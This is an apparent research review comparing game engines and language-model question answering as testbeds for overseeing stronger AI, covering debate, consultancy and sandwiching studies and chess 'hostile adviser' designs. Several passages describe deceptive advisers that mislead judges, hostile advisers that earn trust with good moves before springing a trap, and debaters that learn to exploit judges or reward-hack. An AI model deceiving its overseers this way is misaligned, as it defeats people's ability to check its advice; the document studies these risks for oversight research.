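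Playing out a disputed move is a limited check, even in chess. When two engines disagree about a move, each can play on from its own choice against the other. If one move wins and the other loses, the results will usually reveal it. In the second position of Richard Willis's *AI debate*, the deceptive adviser's move turned White's advantage into a disadvantage, so playing on would very probably have exposed the deception. In the first position, both moves left Black better off. Two strong players might well have reached the same result from either move, and a novice watching those games would have learned nothing about which was stronger.

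Consultancy weakens the check further, because a single adviser who demonstrates a line chooses the moves for both sides and can give the opponent poor replies. The judge needs an independent opponent to detect those poor replies.

These limits follow from how the games work, and the objection still stands despite them. A lie that matters in chess is usually about a losing move, and playing on is most informative after such a move. An experiment that allows playing on will therefore make oversight look easier than it is.

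### Judging a move before the result

The obvious remedy is to forbid playing on. This also exposes a weakness in the argument from the win signal.

During training, a game engine learns from the results of an enormous number of finished games which moves lead to good results on average when strong players continue from there. The judge must decide which of two moves in a position is better by that measure before anyone has played either. The results that trained the engine help the judge only if the judge can see them or has reason to trust what the engine learned.

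Cotra asked how to get a model's best advice and how to tell whether the advice is its best. AlphaGo Zero could be trained on whether it won, which settles the first question, and its record over many games settles the second. But knowing who won doesn't help a person recognize a good move, and Cotra thought that even top players probably couldn't always do that. This reply is an inference from her premises, and she didn't make it herself.

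The experimental designs that would put it into practice have published support, though their proponents were trying to improve Deception Chess, not to answer Cotra. One comment recommended using a single move that strong players agree on but weak players find unclear. This would be faster and less noisy than a whole game. It would also stop the judge from using the results of each adviser's suggestions to learn who is honest, a kind of evidence the commenter considered a little unrepresentative. Alex, the weaker player in the first game, says in *Deception Chess* that he used such evidence, noting who had recommended the move when he landed in a particularly bad position.

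Willis also suggested using isolated positions. One response was that whole games may be more realistic, because liars must often tell the truth to avoid being caught. A hostile AI might similarly offer a mostly sound plan with a few fatal flaws. A further comment was that knowing when to lie is indeed part of the challenge, but a game usually has only a few critical moments, so participants might sit through a whole game in which a deceptive adviser lied only three times.

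A defender of Cotra's view could answer that forbidding the judge to play on from the position is an artificial handicap, like forbidding a judge to read the story under debate. This is partly right, because the experimenter has removed a check that the judge would otherwise have. But lifting the restriction would not close the gap in skill, whereas letting a judge read the story would close the gap in information. The restriction is also less contrived than it sounds, since tournament players must commit to a move without trying it first.

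A rule against playing the game out is harder to enforce than it looks, because advisers who recite long variations are playing it out in words. Willis asked readers of *AI debate* to behave as if in a serious game and to try not to move the pieces. When the lines in the first debate proved too hard to follow, he added a note that readers would probably want an analysis board. Researchers would have to decide how many moves an adviser may quote before it counts as playing the game out.

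### Explaining a move is a fuzzy task

A program can score a move far more easily than an explanation of it. Stockfish can confirm that a knight belongs on a certain square and that a quoted line contains no blunder, but not that the stated reason is the one that matters or that a club player will understand it.

Chris Land, a titled player who volunteered for Deception Chess, observed that written commentary by weak players "tends to be true but not the most relevant". Every sentence in an explanation layer could likewise be correct without helping the reader choose.

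Readers can miss a relevant reason even when an adviser states it. In Willis's first position, the truthful adviser wanted Black to move a bishop to a square where it would control an open file and attack a pawn. The adviser mentioned the attack on the pawn at the end of a paragraph that was mostly about a long variation. The strongest reader to reply noticed the bishop's control of the file but not the attack on the pawn, and chose the other move. Willis thought afterwards that his explanations had not made clear how dominant the bishop would be. Another reader said that the truthful adviser might have been completely honest and "simply unable to convey her thoughts clearly to someone of my Elo".

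KataGo is a more encouraging example. In a conversation Lantz published in *Go Lives*, one speaker credits part of the program's popularity to a change in what it reports. Earlier Go programs gave a player's chance of winning. KataGo also estimates the lead in points, which is how people judge the game, and this immediately made it more useful for study. The improvement didn't come from stronger play, so people could still get more useful information from a superhuman program after the win signal had made it strong. Still, an estimated lead doesn't explain why a player is ahead, and students of Go have no reason to suspect that KataGo's output is deliberately misleading.

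Explaining moves does much better on Cotra's tests than playing moves does. It needs human feedback, because only people can show whether an explanation helped them. If a language model writes the explanations, it also involves a large generative model. Cotra listed a similar task among the methods that might help less capable supervisors. In that method, models explain what they are doing in simpler terms that connect with what the supervisors understand. Applying this to a game engine is again an extension of her argument.

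It might seem that a good enough answer key would make explanation easy to score after all. An experimenter could record how often judges accept good and bad moves and compute

D = P(accept | good move) − P(accept | bad move)

A judge who accepts 80% of the good moves and 30% of the bad ones has a D of 0.5, while one who accepts everything has a D of 0. Explanations that raise D help the judge tell good moves from bad ones. But D measures only the judge's verdicts, not whether the adviser's reasons were true. In the first Deception Chess game, a dishonest adviser talked Alex out of a blunder with a warning the adviser thought he had made up, and this would have counted as a success under D. Training explanations to raise D could therefore reward convincing falsehoods about good moves. That would bring back, in the commentary, the outer alignment problem that the win signal removed from the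 game.

Defenders of the original view can fairly reply that if the difficult part of the experiment is what a language model tells people, the engine serves only as an answer key, and researchers might as well study language models on subjects that matter more than chess. The engine's remaining advantage is that it can provide answers human experts don't know.

### The questions that remain

Cotra's objection holds for research on how to train a system when nobody can write down what they want from it, and on how to make a model apply knowledge it has but isn't using. Nobody will learn how to get honest medical advice from a language model by training a stronger Go program, and an unmodified engine won't show whether a capable system would start deceiving its supervisors on its own.

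This view is a much weaker objection to research on the judge. In another comment on her draft, Yudkowsky described the problem of keeping a system from fooling people who are easy to fool, in a subject where people who are harder to fool can check the answers. He found this problem potentially interesting in its own right. A chess study could use club players as the people who are easy to fool and a long engine search to check the answers, and the win signal would not make the club players any harder to fool.

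The results can be informative even if the advisers don't lie. One participant in the Deception Chess discussion asked whether there is a level of advice above which a judge is always guessing, and whether judges tend to side with worse advisers because those advisers are closer to their own level and agree with them. The commenter thought researchers should gain some understanding of these questions before asking how much worse deception makes things. Both questions concern what a weaker person can recognize, and researchers can test them in chess using advisers of every strength from beginner to Stockfish.

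## The view that language-model question answering was the better place to work

Researchers who built oversight experiments around language models explained their designs without arguing against chess or Go. The case for question answering therefore comes from the reasons they gave for choosing it and what they learned from doing so.

### Why question answering appealed

Language models are the systems that people most want to oversee, because developers sell them as sources of advice and readers often can't tell when that advice is wrong. Systems that "broadly exceed our abilities" were not yet available, but Bowman and colleagues expected that researchers could practice on many, though not all, of the difficulties of overseeing them by using a language model that experts could still correct.

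A language model can also argue for whichever answer the experimenter assigns and respond to follow-up questions. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that debate puts even a well-behaved model under pressure to mislead, because one side has to defend a wrong answer. Researchers can therefore study misleading advice without first finding a dishonest model. To do the same with a game engine, they would have to build a system that explains its moves and then make those explanations deceptive.

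Question sets with answer keys were ready to use. One is QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words. Its creators gave some readers 45 seconds with a text and others as long as they liked. Michael and colleagues used the questions that most hurried readers got wrong and all unhurried readers got right, as did Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. These questions have agreed answers that are hard to find at a glance.

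To make a judge weaker than the adviser, the experimenter only has to withhold the story, whether the judge is a person or a model. Quotations from the story also give the judge evidence to trust. Khan and colleagues used a program that marked quotations matching the text, and they told judges to believe only those. They wrote that without such a tool, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its own answer was right.

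Developers can also use methods tested on a language model to train it. Khan and colleagues measured a debater's persuasiveness by how often judges chose its answer, which requires no answer key. A developer could use the same measure to reward a model for winning debates on questions nobody has settled. A better explanation layer for Stockfish would not improve a language model in this way.

Ajeya Cotra's objection to games also applies in part to question answering, since a program can mark a multiple-choice test as easily as it can score a game of Go. Defenders of question answering can reply that researchers use the answer key only to mark the judge's verdict, not to help the judge reach it, but anyone proposing a chess study can make the same argument.

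### Results from 2022 to 2024

Bowman and colleagues were the first to test sandwiching. They gave participants a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters and two sets of questions. The first was MMLU, which consists of exam questions from high-school to professional level. Nothing was hidden from the participants, but they lacked specialist knowledge, so this was closer to a gap in skill than in information. The second was QuALITY, with a time limit that left them too little time to read.

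With the assistant, participants averaged 75% on MMLU and 77% on QuALITY. The assistant alone scored at most 66% and 67%, and participants alone scored even lower. Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each answer choice separately and reset the conversation in between, to see whether the assistant would contradict itself. On QuALITY, they asked it for quotations and then looked for them in the story.

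The assistant also made people more confident, sometimes wrongly. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues listed this among the study's limitations, because people overseeing a system on open questions won't have that feedback.

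In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges differed from debaters and consultants only in the information they had. Nineteen people, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. Under the study's scoring rule, a judge who gave each answer a 50% chance at the start and stopped there would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so judges in the consultancies did worse on average than if they had stopped at the start.

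When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a person did. Michael and colleagues thought debate might become more useful as models got better at arguing and deceiving.

Khan and colleagues tested that idea with stronger debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that had not seen the story selected the most persuasive one. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with consultancy, while model judges reached 76% and 54%. Judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. A persuasive advocate for the wrong answer faces an equally persuasive opponent in debate but none in consultancy.

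Khan and colleagues acknowledged that the adviser in their set-up was stronger "only in access to information", while future models may differ in reasoning or some other skill. They also noted that their debaters had been through training that encourages honesty, so the result might not hold for a model inclined to deceive.

Kenton and colleagues broadened the test to nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million model outputs. They hid an article from the judge in three tasks. They hid nothing in the other six, where the judge was just less skilled than the models it was judging. Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but when nothing was hidden, the judge did little or no better with debate than when answering alone.

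When the consultant chose its own answer, judges were equally convinced whether it was right or wrong. Training a model on those judgments would reinforce its mistakes. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing a wrong choice, but also somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

Working on the same questions let these groups check one another's findings. Debate between AI advisers didn't help on QuALITY in 2023, but it did in 2024, when the arguments were stronger and more carefully selected. Kenton and colleagues then found that the benefit extended to other reading tasks and other models, but that more persuasive debaters improved accuracy less than Khan and colleagues had reported. Chess has no comparable series of oversight studies.

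### Later studies and the move into training

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people who already held beliefs about COVID-19, whereas Michael and colleagues had used judges with no initial opinion. After debates, human judges assessed claims correctly 70.1% of the time. Language models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. The obstacle in this study was the judges' own convictions rather than a hidden text or a lack of skill.

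Carro and colleagues studied judges who both held prior beliefs and were less skilled than the debaters. Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life, in front of judges with no expertise in them. The judges had access to at least as much text as the debaters. By design, about half of them began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%, but consultancy did not produce this gain.

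That is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%. Debate was less dependable with AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop was not statistically significant.

Judges' accuracy in the main experiments has to be compared with different scores for guessing, which are 25% for Bowman and colleagues' questions, with four possible answers, and 50% for the others, with two.

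| Experiment | What the judge lacked | Alone | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, MMLU | Specialist knowledge | 57% | 75% | Not tested |
| Bowman and colleagues, QuALITY | Time to read the story | 49% | 77% | Not tested |
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | The story | About chance | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 advisers | The story | About chance | 80% | 78% |
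| Khan and colleagues, human judges | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | The story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Carro and colleagues, human judges | Knowledge of the topic | 41% before debate, 51% before consultancy | 49% | 58% |

Human judges did far better with debate when they lacked only the text of a story than when they lacked knowledge of the topic. What the judges lacked may not fully explain this result, because the studies differ in many other ways. In particular, Carro and colleagues deliberately started many judges on the wrong side. But the high scores that made debate look promising all come from experiments in which a short quotation could supply the missing information.

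Researchers have since begun to use debate in training, as its proponents intended. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak judge sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and its verdict serves as the reward signal. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical reasoning rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

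Carro and colleagues also credit a 2026 paper by Kenton and colleagues with the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than training on another AI model's ratings. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Results like these are the best argument for having worked with language models, because they concern how a model changes when a weak judge rewards it. An unmodified engine can't replace the model in such an experiment.

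### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, offered a less favorable explanation of Bowman and colleagues' success on MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the assistant's answers to the rest. People who do this can score higher than either they or the assistant would alone, without noticing any of the assistant's mistakes.

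A little algebra shows how well this can work. Suppose that a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions and defers on the others, and that the model is right on a share m of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. Then

accuracy = k + (1 − k)m

and the gain over the model alone is k(1 − m).

Participants scored 57.2% on MMLU without help. If they guessed among the four choices whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew about 43% of the answers. The assistant also scored 57.2% when asked the questions directly. If participants kept the answers they knew and used the assistant's for the rest, and the assistant was equally accurate on those, they would score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Assisted participants scored 75.4%.

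The match doesn't prove that they followed this rule. People have partial knowledge, and the assistant did better when asked to reason step by step. But a gain of that size could have happened without anyone catching an error.

The formula also shows why the strategy stops working as models improve. With k at 0.43, the gain is about 18 percentage points when the model is right 57% of the time, but only about 2 when it is right 95% of the time. Even 2 points is an overestimate, because the formula assumes the model is wrong as often on questions the person can answer as on the others. Once the model correctly answers every question the person can, overruling it never helps.

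Recchia and colleagues based their explanation on Bowman and colleagues' data. Participants took an average of 4.5 turns in MMLU conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. The difference was larger in a replication, where the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had been exposing the assistant's errors, one might have expected longer conversations to end in correct answers more often.

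This evidence is indirect, because people probably ask more about hard questions, which they are more likely to get wrong anyway. Recchia and colleagues presented the analysis as exploratory and said only that the strategy might explain some of the gain. They found no such pattern on QuALITY, where participants could check the assistant's quotations against the story.

They then ran two experiments with questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants were unlikely to know anything about these questions that the model didn't. Each question had two possible answers, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Its initial answers were right 75% of the time.

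In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions before and after talking to an OpenAI chatbot. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have done better by accepting the chatbot's initial answers. Half of them saw arguments for both sides before the conversation. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong.

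In 72 conversations, the participant gave the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot itself had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In another 40, participants had drawn out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several questions. Recchia and colleagues warned that looking for contradictions would be much less useful against a model that lied consistently.

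In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. They saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list GPT-4 had written of things to look up. This group scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and this included people who received a bonus for each correct answer.

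Recchia and colleagues blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants may have treated each true detail they found in GPT-4's reasoning as a reason to trust its conclusion. A separate group of ten people who did their own research without AI help also averaged 73%, and the best two outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but the result raises the possibility that seeing the model's answer first was a handicap.

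Recchia and colleagues acknowledge many of the experiments' limits. The experiments tested only simple methods, on questions with two possible answers, and participants in the first experiment spent a median of seven minutes on each question. Legal and medical experts and a Lojban specialist judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to help. The failure of these methods is therefore weak evidence about whether a full debate would have failed too.

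Another criticism applies to most comparisons with debate. The experimenter assigns the consultant the right answer only half the time, so a judge who always defers to the consultant scores 50%. A chatbot that gives its own answer is usually right, so deferring to it is much harder to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method with human judges had beaten consulting a modern frontier model that chooses its own answer. Carro and colleagues' 2026 study isn't such a test, because they also assigned the consultant's answer.

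Better judges can also reach the right answer without relying on the debate. In the debates that Engels and colleagues studied, more capable judge models were right more often. Recchia and colleagues noted that the questions stayed equally hard throughout, so a stronger judge may have already known more of the answers. Ruling this out requires questions that even the strongest judge can't answer alone, and those become harder to find as models improve.

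### Waiting for models to overtake people

A defender of Bowman and colleagues' choice could add that language models were improving quickly, so researchers only had to wait for real gaps in ability to appear in subjects that matter more than chess. The models would also provide arguments that judges could question. Developments in 2026 partly supported this view.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. Few mathematicians, if any, would be likely to match that score across so many specialties.

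The people who wrote the problems still know the answers, so a study using them would be a very demanding form of sandwiching. The model would also make almost no natural errors for judges to catch, since a score of 97.6% leaves only about one wrong answer. Experimenters would have to assign the model false answers to defend, as they do in debate.

Answer keys at this level are also hard to get right. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the correction addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. An experimenter using a flawed problem could mark a judge wrong for rejecting a bad answer.

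On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with mathematical results that existing answer keys do not cover. Many came with proofs written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

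Lean can check a mathematical proof much as an engine can check a chess move, without relying on a person cleverer than the author. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, because a correct proof of a different statement doesn't establish the theorem. The unformalized manuscripts pose the real oversight problem, because readers must decide whether to believe arguments that may be beyond them. For the same reason, nobody can yet use those manuscripts to grade the readers' judgments.

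A third development is that AI systems have become more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Michael and colleagues suggested in 2023 that AI debate showed no advantage because GPT-4 couldn't yet argue or deceive as well as a person. Weak persuasion is no longer a good reason to expect current systems to be easy to judge.

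The gap in persuasiveness between people and language models is real, and it bears directly on debate's assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, whereas Stockfish can't persuade at all. But a decision to donate has no correct answer, so a model's success at raising money doesn't show whether people can still recognize the truth when a very persuasive adviser argues against it. An oversight experiment would have to test persuasive models on claims that someone can verify.

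### The remaining advantage of an engine

Language models now outperform most people, and perhaps everyone in some areas, at tasks where they can also explain their answers. Game engines are therefore no longer the only systems with a large enough lead over humans to study. Grading is still a problem, however. Question answering was attractive partly because experts had already supplied the answers, and that advantage disappears in each subject as models overtake the experts.

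Mathematics comes closest to combining the advantages of question answering and chess. A researcher could take a theorem with a Lean proof, introduce a subtle mistake into a copy of the written proof and ask judges which version to trust. A language model would advise the judges, the argument could be too hard for them, and the researcher would know where the mistake was. This is probably a better test than chess for anyone mainly interested in how people follow long arguments.

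Lean is less helpful when a model makes a new claim whose truth is unknown. If the model fails to produce a formal proof, the theorem may be false, or its proof may just be hard to formalize. An engine, however, can score any legal position and can score bad moves as well as good ones. An experimenter can use it to collect thousands of pairs of moves, discard those where a longer search changes the result, and keep positions that grandmasters would misjudge.

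Engines therefore still have one advantage that most other subjects lack, an easily obtained answer key above human level. The key can be wrong outside the endings that tablebases cover, and chess has no equivalent of a faulty medical source or a badly worded legal question. But the key lets researchers grade a judge on questions that no expert could have answered, which Bowman, Michael, Khan, Kenton and their colleagues could not do with QuALITY or MMLU.

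## The view that the field passed over useful evidence

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) set out a plan for testing oversight with superhuman chess programs two years before Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching study. Miller and colleagues hoped that someone concerned with alignment would carry out the plan. People who think the field missed an opportunity can point to this plan and to what chess players had already learned from working with engines.

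### Friendly and hostile advisers

In Miller and colleagues' proposal, an oracle is an AI system that can only send and receive messages. They wanted to practise on a small version of a future oracle that would be highly capable and whose aims nobody could verify.

In Miller and colleagues' version, a player faces an opponent of equal strength and receives advice from a program far better than both. The adviser is either friendly, trained to help the player win, or hostile, trained to make the player lose. The player knows the probability of each but not which one they have. Hostile advisers would be common enough that always obeying the advice is worse than always ignoring it, so the player can gain only by telling some of the good advice from the bad.

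The plan was to start with programs in all four roles (the player, the two advisers and the opponent), because training would take millions of games. People would take over as players later. The opponent would train separately, with no information about the advisers. This matches how a real oracle would likely be used, since people would probably first ask it about the natural world rather than how to beat a rival who knew about it.

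The main result would be the minimum chance that the adviser is friendly for its advice to be worth following. Miller and colleagues would consider a minimum of 40% worse news than one of 20%.

A simple model, which is not theirs, shows what this number measures. Let p be the probability that the adviser is friendly, g the average gain from accepting a friendly suggestion and h the average loss from accepting a hostile one. If the player accepts a share a of friendly suggestions and a share b of hostile ones, listening pays when

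p > bh / (ag + bh)

If g and h are equal, a player who accepts every suggestion needs p to be above 50%. A player who accepts 80% of friendly suggestions and 53% of hostile ones needs p to be above about 40%. If that player accepted only 20% of hostile suggestions, the threshold would fall to 20%. The better the player is at spotting bad advice, the less trustworthy the adviser has to be. The model is crude, since a real player would probably accept fewer suggestions as p fell.

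Consultancy experiments with language models don't find this cutoff, because they give the adviser the wrong answer half the time, which fixes p at 50%. Miller and colleagues wanted to vary p.

Miller and colleagues suggested having players choose a move before hearing the advice, to see whether they were listening. Players could then only keep that move or switch to one the adviser had proposed.

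Following advice doesn't always show that a player has judged it well. A player who is close to losing may try any suggestion, even one from an adviser who is probably hostile. Miller and colleagues gave the example of a prize behind one of N doors. If the player can open only one door and the adviser knows where the prize is, the player should follow the advice whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/N, however little the player understands. They proposed tracking the player's estimated chance of winning so researchers could recognize such cases. Another option was a form of Go in which players try to maximize their final score, so they nearly always have points left to lose.

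### Why a good record may not earn trust

Both kinds of adviser need to understand people as well as chess. A hostile adviser has to find moves that look good to the player and fail a few moves later. If the opponent misses the refutation, the player may notice the trap and stop taking the advice. But if the adviser gives too many good moves first, the player may reach a position they can win without help.

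A friendly adviser has trouble too, because the best move can look absurd to a person. It may have to recommend moves that both are strong and look strong, and a hostile adviser can copy any reassurance the friendly one gives.

In a 2021 workshop version of the paper, Miller and colleagues used two small games to show when a player can learn whether their adviser is friendly or hostile. In the first, the player opens two doors in turn, with advice before each. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly adviser names the large prize first. A hostile adviser has no reason to do so, because it would give up the large prize to gain trust for a second choice in which only the small prize remained. Finding the large prize first therefore proves that the adviser is friendly.

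The second game adds a trap behind one door. The trap goes off only if the player opens that door second, and the player then loses far more than the large prize is worth. A hostile adviser will now give away the large prize to win the player's trust, so nothing a friendly adviser does in the first round can distinguish it from a hostile one.

Chess is more like the second game, because one blunder can undo thirty good moves. One of the liars in the first game of *Deception Chess* planned to exploit this by being honest until late in the game. An experiment with engines could measure how much people trust a good record and how much worse they do because of it.

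Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no study that had built these advisers, though that is too little searching to rule one out. Some of the parts needed to build them exist. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a chess program trained on human games to predict the moves of players at a chosen level. It also introduced a network that predicts whether a person is about to make a large mistake. Someone designing a hostile adviser could use Maia to find bad moves that a club player would be inclined to make anyway.

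### What a real gap offers

When the adviser is a superhuman engine, the experimenter doesn't have to weaken the judge. The judge may use any help except another engine, which would be a second superhuman adviser.

Grandmasters can also be judges. In sandwiching, the experts have to do the grading, so the experiment can't show how well experts would oversee a system more capable than they are. Chess researchers could give the same advice to beginners, club players and grandmasters to see whether expertise helps. They could also keep the judges the same and change the engine's strength.

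Engines offer an unlimited supply of new questions. A dataset such as QuALITY has a fixed number of questions, and a language model may have seen them during training. *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (Keren, 2026) reports that people add about 100 million games a month to Lichess, a free chess site. Researchers could develop a method on some positions, discard them and test it on others that no participant had seen.

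The least obvious advantage of game engines is that experimenters can't tell good advice from bad without checking the engine's answer. Anyone running a QuALITY debate can read the story, see which debater is lying and adjust the rules to expose that kind of lie. The people overseeing a superhuman system won't be able to do this, and a researcher who plays chess at club level can't do it with Stockfish. The researcher has to settle on a method before finding out whether it worked. This depends on self-discipline, because the engine's answer is available at any time.

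Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) made a similar argument for chess as a research subject in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* They wrote that few fields combine formal rules, well-developed human expertise, superhuman machines and decisions that outsiders can check. They classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and placed only seven under human-machine synergy. Even that category doesn't separate teams that outperform either partner alone from people who play better with help.

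### Freestyle chess

From 2005, chess players informally compared people, machines and teams of the two. In freestyle chess, players may use any computer help during the game. A person and a machine playing together are called a centaur.

Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish two ways in which a centaur can succeed. Let P(H) be the person's score alone, P(A) the machine's and P(H+A) the score of the two together:

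augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

A beginner who copies Stockfish's moves plays far better than they would alone (augmentation), but no better than Stockfish (no synergy). When an adviser is honest, a person's judgment improves the decisions only if there is synergy. With a hostile adviser, though, the person does well just by not being misled.

Eight large freestyle tournaments took place online between 2005 and 2008. Two amateurs using three computers won the first, beating teams that included strong grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) lists the amateurs' US Chess Federation ratings as 1685 and 1398. Two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors and specialized chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

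This looks like strong evidence of synergy, but later results were less clear. In the second event, a team using Hydra beat a centaur team in the last round to take the title, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In the sixth, a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first in the qualifier, according to Nickel's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*. It then finished sixth in the final, which was won by a team led by the developer of the chess program Rybka, according to Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*.

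The organizers of the PAL/CSS Freestyle tournaments concluded that people with machines were considerably stronger than engines alone. But ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund* explains that they banned automatic engine play from the seventh event on. The last two tournaments therefore can't test that conclusion.

*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the quality of the moves instead of the results. It covers 850 freestyle performances and about as many by engines from the same years, all analysed with Stockfish 4. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that agreed most often with Stockfish's choice of move. But the teams' average error was slightly larger than the engines', so which side played better depends on the measure.

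Nobody assigned people to teams at random in these tournaments, and the strongest teams may have had better hardware or prepared more. The engines were also not designed to deceive, so a player could misjudge an engine's reliability but didn't have to worry that it was steering them towards a loss.

The engines of 2008 were also much weaker than today's. Ciancarini and Pareschi cite research by Krakowski and colleagues in which ordinary chess skill mattered less once players had strong engines, and skill at choosing and configuring the engines mattered more. They argue that as a machine becomes stronger relative to a person, the person has fewer chances to improve its moves but just as many to make them worse.

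In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) tried to reproduce the centaurs' success using only programs. A version of Maia rated 1900 stood in for the person, and Leela for the machine. When they disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. In each test, the team played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish.

When Maia and Leela were about equally strong, Maia scored 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. Using a chess engine as the manager that chose between their moves raised the team's score to about 0.48, and letting that engine search much deeper added little. A manager that had learned only from the results of past choices reached 0.54, without being shown the rules of chess or the proposed moves. It had apparently learned whose move to choose in each kind of position. A manager that could play out both moves against the actual opponent scored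 0.80.

When Leela was much stronger than Maia, only the manager that could play moves out still did better than Leela alone. This result is discouraging for human oversight, because people deciding whether to follow an AI system's plan usually can't try both options first. But no people took part in these experiments, and neither adviser was set up to mislead the manager.

### A few hints, and a partner of unknown strength

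Keren's 2026 study of cheating measured how much a few engine moves are worth. Two equally matched, weakened copies of Stockfish played each other, while a full-strength copy occasionally chose a move for White. White's average score was 0.51 without help. With one, two, three or four well-timed moves from the full-strength copy, it rose to 0.67, 0.77, 0.85 and 0.91. By the Elo formula, a player needs a rating lead of about 400 points to expect a score of 0.91.

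In one method, the helper estimated how White would do after the helper's move and after the moves White was likely to play, and stepped in when the difference was large enough. Timing mattered far more than the number of moves, since five moves at random points raised the score only to 0.585. A hostile adviser might also need to step in only a few times, at well-chosen points, though Keren didn't test this.

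The helper in this study was always honest, and the weaker program always obeyed. People would probably gain less than the program did. Keren found that people convert good positions into wins less reliably than engines do, and suggested subtracting about 0.08 from the scores to allow for this. The results show how much is at stake when someone accepts or rejects advice, but no one in the study had to decide whether to accept it.

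A study of how people decide when to rely on a machine used hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. Each person teamed up with Maia and chose at every turn which role to take. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* described an early stage with eight players. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), which Yang co-wrote, extended the study to 21 players.

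Participants' ratings ranged from 400 to 2200. They knew that their partner was an AI but not that it played at about 1500. Over 1,167 moves they changed roles 405 times, and the moves that followed a change were worse on average. In a study of eight players, Yang found that people were more likely to switch in complicated positions. Nargund and colleagues studied 21 players and found no significant difference in how critical the positions were before a switch, so conclusions from such small samples can easily change.

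Players rated their trust in Maia at 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some tested it, for instance by letting it choose the piece when the right choice was obvious. One became convinced it was playing badly on purpose, and another thought it could find good moves but sometimes chose not to. Maia makes mistakes because it imitates people, and these players mistook its errors for sabotage. Any study of hostile advisers would have to count such false alarms, since people who distrust every odd move will also reject good advice.

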